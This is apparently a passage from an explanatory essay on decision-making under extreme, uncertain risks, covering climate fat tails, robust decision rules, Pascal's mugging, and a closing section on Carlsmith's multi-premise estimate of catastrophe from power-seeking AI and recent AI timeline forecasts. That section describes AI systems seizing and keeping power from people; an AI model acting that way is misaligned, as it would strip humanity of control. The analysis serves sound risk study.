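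Nordhaus also looked for an upper limit on climate sensitivity in 400,000 years of Antarctic ice. The ice records both temperature and carbon dioxide, which rose and fell together. Warming also released carbon dioxide, so attributing the whole relationship to carbon dioxide's effect on temperature should overstate the sensitivity. Doing so gave about 11°C, and Nordhaus suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12°C. Such a limit would remove the infinity, but it assumes that a much hotter planet would respond as the Earth did during the ice ages. Weitzman had argued that even with a firm limit on temperature, the damage from extreme warming would be almost unlimited for practical purposes, because nobody knows how bad it would be. At 10°C of warming, Nordhaus's model implies a loss of 19% of consumption, while a simple formula used by the economist Robert Pindyck implies 91%.

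Another objection is that the theorem involves no choice of policy. Even if the first unit saved has infinite value, society need not save everything, because once it has set aside a guaranteed minimum, the next unit has only finite value. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts this reasoning but doubts that any policy can guarantee a minimum, since carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. Cutting emissions may make the worst outcomes less probable without ruling them out. Millner combines the feedback formula's tail with the usual assumption that damage grows with the square of temperature. If emission cuts don't make that tail thinner, expected welfare is infinitely bad under every policy for any η above 1.5.

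### Taking the infinity out

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, instead rejected the assumption of unlimited marginal utility. Zero consumption usually means death, so the value of an extra unit should become very large as consumption approaches zero, but not infinite. Pindyck compared two distributions for warming by the end of the century, each with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 20°C is 0.0045% under the thin-tailed exponential distribution and 1.7% under the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. Pindyck assumed that consumption is 1/(1 + T) after T degrees of warming and that η is 2.

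Pindyck then assumed that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. For several such caps, his formulas give the following expected marginal utilities, where 1 is the value without warming.

| Marginal utility stops rising at | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 50°C | 13.0 | 39.3 |
| No cap | 13.0 | infinite |

With a low cap, preventing warming is worth more under the thin tail than under the heavy tail, because the thin tail puts more probability on moderate warming. Any cap removes the infinity, as Pindyck argued. But under the heavy tail, the value of preventing warming more than quadruples as the cap rises from 6°C to 50°C, and no one has observed a human society after either amount of warming.

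Weitzman's defence rested on that sensitivity. His original article had already put a floor under consumption, and the theorem describes what happens as that floor approaches zero. He linked the floor to how much people would pay to avoid a risk of death. If someone would want an extra 1% of a year's consumption to accept a one-in-10,000 risk of dying, their life is worth 100 times their annual consumption. A civilisation might be worth far more per person. With η = 2, Weitzman's utility function implies that people should pay up to 33% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of losing everything if the multiple is 100, 83% if it is 1,000 and 98% if it is 10,000.

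Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, concluded that economists can remove the infinity but are left with a large number that depends on details they don't understand. He didn't want to abandon cost-benefit analysis, and he admitted that his theory couldn't determine how much more society should spend on cutting emissions. But someone who gives the heavy and thin tails equal probability should lean towards the policy suited to the heavy one, just as a homeowner with conflicting advice about fire insurance shouldn't decide by tossing a coin. In the table, with a cap at 50°C, the average of the heavy-tail and thin-tail values is 26, twice the thin-tail value.

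Nordhaus suggested that society could correct its course as it learned more. Weitzman answered that about 35% of any added carbon dioxide is still in the air after a century and 20% after a thousand years, so a warning might come too late.

Millner considers the objection to unlimited marginal utility the only one that holds up, because the theorem's set-up can be changed to meet the others. That objection leaves a harder question about how a society should value catastrophes. Millner shows that even if every individual puts a finite value on avoiding ruin, some ways of adding up their preferences make ruin infinitely bad for society, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the total however few they are. A catastrophe would also change how many people exist, which the standard models leave out because they implicitly rank outcomes by average welfare. Millner prefers to count each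 life by how far its welfare exceeds a fixed level, which reduces the weight of catastrophes.

### The worst case over a set of models

Weitzman kept expected utility and derived his result from an uncertain standard deviation. Other theorists changed the decision rule, for people who can't settle on one probability distribution. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, explains the motivation with Daniel Ellsberg's well-known thought experiment. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that black has a probability below one-third and the second implies the same for yellow, but the two probabilities must add up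 to two-thirds.

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that does fit. The decision maker keeps a set of probability distributions, calculates each option's expected utility under each distribution, and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. In the urn, the probability of black could be anything from zero to two-thirds. At worst, a bet on red wins with probability one-third and a bet on black never wins. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability two-thirds, while a bet on "red or yellow" might win with probability only one-third.

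Under this rule, the decision depends on which distributions are in the set. Pindyck's heavy-tailed distribution can determine the decision if a climate economist includes it, even if the economist thinks it very implausible, but it has no influence if left out. A set of contaminated priors, like those used to test claims about software, can raise the worst-case probability of any disaster to the full amount of contamination. The rule also offers no protection if the true distribution is outside the set.

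### A penalty for departing from the model

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent replaced the sharp boundary with a penalty. The decision maker starts with a model q but considers every other distribution p as well. The value of an option is the lowest result, over all p, of

expected utility under p + L × R(p, q)

R is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(p/q) under p. It grows as p departs from q. L is a positive number that sets the penalty for that departure. The more an analyst trusts the model, the higher they set L, because only distributions close to q matter when L is high.

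Suppose the model gives a disaster probability q, and the disaster would cost x units of utility. If p is the probability under another distribution, the expression to minimise is

−px + L[p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × e^(x/L)

This looks like Bayes' theorem in odds form, with e^(x/L) in place of the likelihood ratio. But the multiplier comes from the size of the loss, which is not evidence that the disaster will happen. For q = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives these results:

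| Loss | Probability the decision maker acts on | Highest price for removing the risk | Expected loss under the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5L | 0.015% | 0.00015L | 0.000005L |
| 10L | 2.2% | 0.022L | 0.00001L |
| 15L | 77% | 1.5L | 0.000015L |
| 20L | 99.8% | 6.2L | 0.00002L |

Doubling the loss from 10L to 20L raises the probability used in the decision from about 2.2% to nearly 100%. This probability, shown in the second column, applies to small changes in the loss, so someone facing a loss of 10L would pay about 2.2% of a unit to make the disaster one unit less severe. To remove the risk completely, they would pay 0.022L, about a tenth of 2.2% of the loss, because the probability they act on shrinks as the loss does. That is still about 2,000 times the expected loss under the model.

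If the model gives the disaster a probability of exactly zero, multiplying by e^(x/L) still gives zero, so the decision maker ignores the disaster, however large the loss. Any distribution that gave it a positive probability would incur an infinite penalty. This decision rule can therefore exaggerate a risk that the model includes, but it can't add one that the modeller ruled out in breach of Cromwell's rule.

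The dismal theorem is a problem for the rule too. The rule's value depends on the average of e^(x/L) under the model, and e^(x/L) grows exponentially with the loss x. If losses follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, and their average is at least L, the value is minus infinity even though expected utility is finite. With a heavy-tailed distribution, the value is minus infinity for every L. Capping the loss makes the value finite, but the choice of cap can then determine the answer, as it did for Weitzman.

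### An axiomatic basis

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) extended the criterion to a set of models and showed which principles of choice lead to penalties of this general kind. Its decision maker has several models with some scientific support but fears that none is correct, and also considers distributions with no scientific support, purely to find out how much harm an error could do. The penalty depends on how far such a distribution lies from the nearest supported model.

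The argument uses two rankings of the options. The first ranks one option above another only if it does at least as well according to every supported model, after allowing for errors in each, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The second ranks every pair, because people eventually have to choose, and it agrees with the first wherever the first ranks a pair. Where the first doesn't rank an uncertain option above a sure one, the second ranks the sure one higher. Together with some more technical conditions, these principles imply a rule that minimises expected utility plus a penalty. Relative entropy is the easiest possible penalty to calculate. As L rises towards infinity, the rule becomes Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst case over the supported models alone.

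### Choosing L

The axioms don't determine L. Since utility has no natural unit, L only has meaning in relation to the losses at stake. A decision maker could infer L from a simpler choice, such as how much they would pay to remove a small, familiar risk that they don't fully understand. But an L that seems reasonable for a loss of 5L, where it raises the probability to 0.015%, raises the probability to near-certainty for a loss of 20L.

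Hansen and Sargent suggested setting L so that the worst-case distribution would be hard to distinguish from the original model using the available data. Suppose the 10⁻⁶ is an annual probability and there have been 100 years without a disaster. By the rule of three, the record is compatible with annual probabilities up to about 3%. For the decision maker to act on no more than 3%, L must be at least about a tenth of the loss. This prevents the absurd 99.8%, which a single safe year would make very hard to believe. But L must then grow in proportion to the loss, so in effect the decision maker is choosing the 3% directly. For a disaster that could happen only once, a safe record is also weak evidence about a future in which conditions have changed.

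Whether such caution is rational depends on what one requires of a probability. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if they had a single probability distribution, and the choices in Ellsberg's urn experiment violate one of those axioms. Formenti cites the reply that any particular prior is arbitrary unless frequencies or a real symmetry support it, and that admitting this may be more rational than choosing a prior just to be consistent. Weitzman saw less need for a special decision rule, because in his theorem ordinary expected utility already produces extreme caution once the standard deviation is uncertain.

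Another option is the total-probability formula. If the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw are both one in a thousand, as before, the formula raises the probability of disaster from 10⁻⁶ to only about 2 × 10⁻⁶. This result doesn't depend on the loss L, but it requires an estimate of the disaster's probability if the model is wrong. The entropy penalty doesn't require that estimate, but its answer depends on L.

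### When every option could end in disaster

Caution is easiest to apply when one option is safe. Weitzman pointed out that several remedies for climate change, including nuclear power, storing carbon under the ocean floor and reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, also have heavy tails. If the possible losses are unlimited whether or not we use these remedies, expected utility can be minus infinity for every option, so it can't rank them.

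The entropy penalty can rank options with limited losses, but it may reverse the model's ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that continued warming has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss of 10L, and that reflecting sunlight would prevent that loss but has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of 20L. Under the model, the expected loss from warming is 500 times that from reflecting sunlight. With the penalty, warming counts as a loss of 3.1L and reflecting sunlight as a loss of 6.2L, so the decision maker would accept the warming. Someone who applied the same caution only to the new technology would make the same decision without noticing how much it depended on L.

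The rule behaves quite differently when two disasters are equally bad. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that a decision maker with this kind of penalty bets on whichever event every supported model makes more probable. Suppose one option has a two-in-a-million chance of disaster according to a thoroughly tested model, and another has a one-in-a-million chance according to a model that nobody has tested under the relevant conditions. With a single L and no other models, the decision maker always takes the second option. They have to add a rival model in which that option's disaster is more probable to act on their greater distrust of the second estimate.

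## Pascal's mugging: tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about rational choice in which a stranger names the stakes and can make them as large as he likes. Economists who study climate change, by contrast, can argue about how much a society has to lose. Philosophers use the thought experiment to test the standard advice to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of how good its outcomes are. The name plays on Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it worth living as a believer.

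In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill a vast number of people. Mathematicians can write that number as 3↑↑↑↑3. With two arrows, the same notation gives about 7.6 trillion, and with three it gives a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion 3s high. Yudkowsky was thinking about AI design. A person would laugh and walk away, but a program that multiplied each probability by its stake might pay.

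The best-known version is Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to pay Pascal several times the value of his wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over today. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 of getting ten times the value, but a much smaller chance of getting 2,000 times, because the mugger probably doesn't have that much money. The mugger then claims to be a magician who can grant any finite amount of happy life. Pascal puts the probability that he has such powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger names his offer, 10¹⁸ happy days, only after Pascal has settled on this probability. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the offer has an expected value of 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸, or 100 happy days, so he hands the wallet over.

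### How the stakes outrun the probability

Pascal can't answer "zero" without breaking Cromwell's rule, but the rule alone doesn't oblige him to pay. Let p(N) be the probability that the mugger will deliver N happy days. Cromwell's rule only requires p(N) to be above zero for every N. If p(N) were 1/N², the offer would be worth N × 1/N², or 1/N, so larger promises would be less attractive. But Pascal gives one probability for all promises before he hears the number, so the mugger can promise enough to make paying seem worthwhile. The same is true for any listener whose utility has no upper limit if p(N) falls more slowly than 1/N.

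Yudkowsky argued that under a common way of setting priors, the stakes a mugger promises can grow much faster than their probability shrinks. This method halves the prior for each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis, so one that takes 20 bits starts at about one in a million. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains why this penalty protects against some muggers. Suppose the mugger promises to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives. A full description of his universe and his motives might well take more than 332 bits, which brings the prior below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Now suppose he promises to save a googolplex of lives, or 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. Offsetting those stakes would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits, but "a googolplex" takes only a few more bits to describe than "10¹⁰⁰".

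By this standard Bostrom's mugger promises a modest amount, and Yudkowsky would assign the promise a probability below 10⁻¹⁸. Larger numbers cause a worse problem, even if nobody ever meets a mugger, because every action has some minute chance of affecting a googolplex of people. When someone adds up probability times utility over more and more complicated hypotheses, the terms keep growing and the sum never converges, much as in the dismal theorem.

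### A penalty for leverage

The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the prior in proportion to the number of people affected, an adjustment Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. If a single decision settles the fate of N people, only a few people can be in a position to make it, so someone picked at random from all N has roughly a one in N chance of being among them. Multiplying that chance by the N people at stake gives a constant, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

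He worries that it stops people from learning. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger responds to a refusal by tearing open the sky, and passers-by scream. The listener still refuses, because with a prior of one in a googolplex, he would need evidence that is a googolplex times more likely if the mugger is honest than if the mugger is lying. No experience can be that strong, since the chance that the listener's neurons rearranged themselves to fake it is always greater than one in a googolplex. Such a prior obeys Cromwell's rule because it is above zero, but it behaves exactly like zero. In a second story, a physicist finds simple equations that fit every telescope observation of dark energy. Her colleague rejects them because they would let humanity's descendants create a googolplex of people, which would give the present generation too much leverage.

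The penalty is easier to overcome when the stakes fit inside the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes that humanity's future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that its fate depends on the hundred billion people who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of them is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming it takes about 226 bits of evidence, which ordinary experience of living on Earth easily supplies.

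Even with the larger numbers, the listener's behaviour can be sensible. If the torn sky is a billion times likelier under the mugger's story, the probability rises from 1/N to a billion/N, and paying saves a billion lives in expectation. The listener hands over five dollars while still almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky found this odd but had no better prior to propose. He also added the older penalty for complexity, because the leverage penalty alone allows haggling. A listener who gives N lives a probability of exactly 1/N could ask the mugger to save N/500 lives for a penny, and would then expect to save a whole life for a penny.

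Yudkowsky says he would react to the torn sky differently, by concluding that he had miscalculated the prior. In the terms used for colliders, he would suspect an argument failure. Suppose a listener's method gives a claim a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and evidence then favours the claim by 10¹⁰ to 1. Bayes' theorem gives a posterior of 10⁻⁹⁰. But if the method has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and the claim's prior should be 10⁻¹² in that case, the overall prior is about 10⁻¹⁸ and the same evidence raises it to about 10⁻⁸.

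This allowance for error lets the listener learn, but it also makes the mugger's argument work again, since 10⁻¹⁸ of a googolplex is still unimaginably large. Yudkowsky proposes revising the prior only after the evidence has arrived. He admits that this is logically incoherent, but argues that nobody has the computing power to work out all the implications of their beliefs in advance.

### Shrinking a wild estimate

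Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, treated the problem as one of measurement. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) begins with a beer-rating website that adds ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, the average for all beers, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with a hundred scores 4.88.

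Karnofsky treats claims about the value of an action in the same way. Suppose experience suggests that the value of actions follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a particular action is worth X, and the error in that estimate follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. Weighting the prior and the estimate by the inverse of their variances gives

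adjusted value = X / (1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 5, but with an error of 10 it shrinks to about 0.1. Karnofsky assumes that the error in a mugger's claim is as large as the claim itself. The adjusted value of a claim of size X is then X/(X² + 1), which is just under 1/X when X is large. By this formula, a threat against one person deserves more attention than a threat against a hundred, and Bostrom's offer of 10¹⁸ days is worth about 10⁻¹⁸ of a day.

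Karnofsky described an argument that sounds cautious, which is that even if an estimate valuing an action at X has a 99.99% chance of being worthless, the action is still worth 0.0001X. In the comments, he accused Ord and colleagues of reasoning this way when they argued that even a 10% chance that their method is right should change how people read safety reports. Ord replied that their method was also Bayesian, but a normal or log-normal prior was wrong both for the mugger and for their own case.

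Ord's objection is strong. Under Karnofsky's bell curve, the prior probability that an action is worth 10¹⁸ or more is about 10 to the power −2 × 10³⁵, far smaller than the probabilities implied by the 25-sigma figures of 2007. If a listener allows one chance in a million that this prior is wrong, and thinks a better one would give the mugger's claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the overall probability returns to 10⁻¹⁶ and the offer is again worth 100 days. Shrinkage works well for charities, where donors have seen many comparable projects, but nobody has a record of past magicians from which to estimate the tail.

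### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Other philosophers would change the decision rule rather than the probabilities. Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people who maximize expected utility can end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". He recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, attribute a similar view to Nicholas J. J. Smith and call it Nicolausian discounting, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli.

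Whether this works depends on which probability has to fall below the threshold. In a lottery with ten billion tickets, each ticket has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of winning. Suspicion that the lottery is rigged hardly changes that figure, so the model's probability and the all-in probability are nearly equal. But a listener might give the mugger's claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ because it sounds suitably small, when 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻²⁰ would have seemed just as reasonable. Giving the three figures equal weight produces an all-in probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, over 300 times the original guess, and nearly all of it comes from the highest figure.

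A threshold of one in a billion dismisses both the ticket and the mugger if it applies to the initial estimate, but only the ticket if it applies to the all-in probability. Yet the ticket is the case where ignoring the probability does demonstrable harm. If tickets cost a cent each and the prize is $10 billion, someone who ignores chances of 10⁻¹⁰ will turn down every ticket, although buying all ten billion would cost $100 million and guarantee the prize.

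For safety reports, the threshold must apply to the all-in probability. In the opening example, the report's estimate of the chance of catastrophe was one in a billion, but the all-in probability was just over one in a million. A regulator who ignores anything below one in ten million would dismiss the first figure and act on the second. If the threshold applied to the report's own estimate, engineers could get a risk dismissed by refining their model.

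Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is usually too imprecise to pin down very small probabilities, and that this sometimes justifies rounding them down to zero. This fits the contrast between the ticket and the mugger better than a fixed threshold does, because we can calculate the ticket's odds from how the lottery works but can only guess the mugger's. But imprecise evidence doesn't show that the true probability is low. Someone who rounded down whenever the evidence was imprecise would ignore a new technology just because nobody had studied it.

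Thresholds also have more general problems. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that they make decisions depend on how people describe the world. With a threshold of one in a million, a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster counts if an analyst lists it as one possibility, but is ignored if the analyst divides it evenly among 10,000 ways the disaster could happen. Someone who uses a threshold also becomes indifferent between two risks below it, even if one is much smaller.

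A better version drops the best and worst outcomes of each option up to a fixed total probability, such as 0.01%, so it doesn't matter how finely the analyst divides them. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) cites Petra Kosonen's argument that even this rule can lead someone to make a series of trades that leaves them worse off. The rule also doesn't address small changes to large probabilities. If a mugger says that humanity has an even chance of survival and that handing over the wallet will raise it by 10⁻¹⁶, none of the outcomes is improbable.

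Suppose someone therefore decides to ignore small differences in probability too, and always prefers a certain benefit to a 1% change in the chance of anything else. Imagine a hundred equally likely situations, and a trade that adds one happy day in every situation but removes a hundred days in one of them. This person accepts the trade, then accepts another like it for each of the other situations. After a hundred trades, every situation has gained and lost a hundred days, so the person is back at the start, despite having considered each trade an improvement. Tarsney proves a general version of this result.

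### Limiting utility

If utility has an upper limit, the mugger can't make his offer arbitrarily valuable by promising more. Suppose Pascal values happy days equally up to 10¹² and doesn't care about any beyond that. If he thinks the mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping his word, no promise can be worth more than 10⁻⁴ of a day to him. The table compares the value of an offer of N units under this limit and under the other approaches, with the wallet worth 1 unit.

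| Units promised (N) | Fixed probability of 10⁻¹⁶ | Leverage penalty, probability 1/N | Karnofsky's shrinkage | Fixed probability, utility limit of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10¹⁸ | 100 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 1 | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻⁴ |

A limit on utility protects Pascal even if his probabilities are badly wrong. With a limit of 10¹², he would refuse any promise unless he thought the mugger had at least one chance in a trillion of keeping it. But if a guaranteed outcome has 99.9999% of the maximum utility, Pascal must prefer it to a 99.999% chance of anything else, however much better. Someone who cares about the good of everyone would also struggle to explain why the thousandth happy life should matter more than the trillionth.

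### Does doubt about the model help the mugger?

Bostrom's mugger appeals to the possibility of error. When Pascal calls the mugger's story improbable, the mugger replies, "we are all fallible, right?" If human fallibility set a minimum probability for every absurd claim, anyone could exploit it by promising a large enough payoff.

No such minimum can apply to every claim. The mugger could promise exactly one day, exactly two days, and so on up to ten billion days. At most one of these promises can come true, but if each had a probability of at least one in a billion, the probabilities would add up to at least 10. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in *Pascal's Muggle* when his mugger asks whether he could make an astronomical number of statements and be wrong only once. He concedes that he couldn't, but says this can't raise the probability of arbitrary claims, because their probabilities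 would then add up to more than 1. This qualifies the million-statement test he had earlier applied to the Large Hadron Collider.

The listener therefore has to divide this doubt among the claims, just as someone who suspects a lottery is rigged has to divide that suspicion among the tickets. Suppose the listener numbers the claims, reserves a probability of one in a thousand for being completely wrong about the world, and gives claim k a share of 1/(k(k + 1)) of it. The shares add up to 1, and the hundredth claim gets a probability of about 10⁻⁷. If that claim promises 10¹⁰⁰ days, its expected value is still about 10⁹³ days. Dividing the doubt removes the minimum probability that applied to every claim, but the mugger's argument fails only if the shares also shrink as the stakes grow.

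Errors in the opposite direction might cancel the expected benefit of paying the mugger. He might kill N people if he gets the money, or a rival magician might reward those who refuse. Let p be the probability that paying saves N lives and q the probability that it causes N deaths. The expected net benefit is N(p − q) lives. If p is 10⁻¹⁶ and q is 0.01% lower, the difference is 10⁻²⁰, so paying saves an expected 0.01 lives when the mugger promises 10¹⁸ and 100 lives when he promises 10²². The mugger can therefore make up for the cancellation of 99.99% of the probability by promising 10,000 times as many lives.

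Opposing possibilities cancel exactly only if they are symmetric, as when a lottery buyer doesn't know which ticket the cheats have picked. Yudkowsky doubts that the mugger's case is symmetric, because the mugger is at least slightly more likely to say what he says if he means to keep his promise than if he means to do the reverse. The argument from symmetry is more persuasive for dropping a pencil, where nobody has given a reason to expect good rather than harm. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a case in between, in which a stranger in a pub asks another drinker for a pint and appeals to the realistic but tiny chance that an everyday action affects humanity's long-term future. Without a reason to think that buying the pint makes that future better rather than worse, the drinker can treat the two possibilities as equal.

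A listener can also misjudge the probability. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue by introducing a friend who advises Pascal to plan for such mistakes. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal always thinks he can tell them apart but can't. Whichever chance he guesses, the true average is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger asks for his guess and makes an offer that appears to be worth 1.5 times the wallet. If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the offer is really worth only 0.75 times the wallet, so he should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is really worth about 7,500 times the wallet.

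Pascal should therefore turn down the muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest. Russell concludes that allowing for error changes which stakes are large enough, but that some stakes still are. Whether Pascal should scale his guess at a probability up or down depends on the kind of error. The average of 10⁻¹⁴, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁶ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁵ and his guesses scatter evenly around it by a factor of ten, they will be too high on average and he should scale them down. If his guess is 10⁻¹⁵ and the true probability is equally likely to be any of the three, he should scale it up.

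### The case for paying

A few philosophers accept fanaticism, the view that a sufficiently large reward can justify a gamble, however unlikely the reward is. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting this view is worse than accepting it. *Summary*, a post about the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example. Replacing a certain benefit with a 99.9999% chance of a far greater one seems to be an improvement. So does multiplying the probability by 0.999999 again and increasing the benefit again. After about 37 million such steps, the chance of any benefit is below 10⁻¹⁶. If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the original certain benefit.

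Anyone who rejects the conclusion must either accept that at some step a tiny loss of probability outweighs any increase in the benefit, however large, or give up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas present the choice as a trilemma between reckless, timid and non-transitive theories. Under a reckless theory, it is worth risking everything for a tiny chance of something sufficiently good. Under a timid theory, an enormously greater reward can fail to justify accepting a slightly lower probability of getting it. Under a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

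Wilkinson adds that the judgements of people who reject fanaticism may depend on distant events they can't affect. If utility has a limit, for example, whether a long shot is worth taking can depend on how many happy lives there are in other galaxies, because those lives determine how close the universe already is to the limit. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper notes that decisions can also depend on extremely small differences in probability, so in practice people would sometimes need arbitrarily precise estimates. Nobody can estimate even the order of magnitude of probabilities like the mugger's.

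Fanaticism also has difficulties with gambles that offer infinitely many possible prizes. In the St Petersburg game, the player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and wins two happy days if that takes one toss, four if two, eight if three, and so on. Every prize is finite, but the expected prize is infinite. A fanatic who values each day equally would therefore swap any prize, once won, for another go at the game, and would even pay a fee to do so. Tarsney uses this to construct a series of choices in which a fanatic predictably ends up with a worse gamble than one that was available at the start. Tarsney concludes that a range of attitudes to long shots can be rational, and that only the most extreme versions of fanaticism and its opposite are irrational.

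Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that the objections to moderate views either defeat only the less plausible versions or raise problems that fanatical views share. Barrett compares theories that break down at the extremes to classical mechanics, which works for moderately sized objects at moderate speeds but not for very small or very fast ones. Similarly, someone who refuses to pay the mugger can keep using expected utility for insurance and medicine, just as engineers still use Newton's laws to build bridges. But physicists can calculate where Newton's laws stop being accurate enough, and moderates have no comparable way to calculate how small a probability must be before they should ignore it.

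## AI catastrophe as a chain of steps: multiplying uncertain probabilities

Nobody can break the mugger's promise into steps and estimate each one, so any probability for it is a guess. Some researchers have tried to do this for catastrophes caused by AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided one route to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them. An existential catastrophe here means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

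Carlsmith's report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that plan with a realistic understanding of what power would let them do. He worries that because power helps with almost any objective, a system with the wrong objectives would have a reason to take power from people and keep it.

| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it |
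|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
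| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Carlsmith called his 5% estimate "highly-unstable" and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022, about a year after publishing it. None of the six probabilities is extreme, but multiplying enough moderate probabilities gives a very small one. Ten steps at 50% each have less than one chance in a thousand of all happening. Even 5% implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. Rob Bensinger objected in a comment on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that this was "an awful lot of confidence".

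### How events have overtaken the first premise

The 65% estimate for timing is now out of date. Forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a research group, show how quickly opinions have moved. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

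Carlsmith's first premise requires less than that, so anyone who accepts these forecasts should put it close to 100%. If the other probabilities stay the same, the product rises from 5% to about 8%. But they should probably change too, because Carlsmith was allowing for arrival dates up to 2070, and an earlier arrival leaves less time to learn how to build safe systems. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to do so. Raising the third premise from 40% to 60% as well would bring the product to about 12%.

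The August forecast also turned out to depend on a model under which the speed-up that followed was very unlikely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. Someone who had thought the model 10% likely to be badly wrong, and a speed-up like this 40% likely if it was, should afterwards have thought the model more likely badly wrong than not.

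One of the new forecasts keeps the old model and discards the simulated futures that don't match the speed-up. Its median date for when AI replaces AI researchers is February 2027, while simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028. Discarding futures changes the probabilities of the model's parameters, but it can't correct whatever fault in the model made the speed-up surprising. Lifland and colleagues looked for it and reached no firm conclusion. Several of the extrapolations also rely on data about the same company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that nobody has independently validated the most influential models, and that forecasters in this field have no resolved forecasts to check their calibration against.

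### Why the product can be too low

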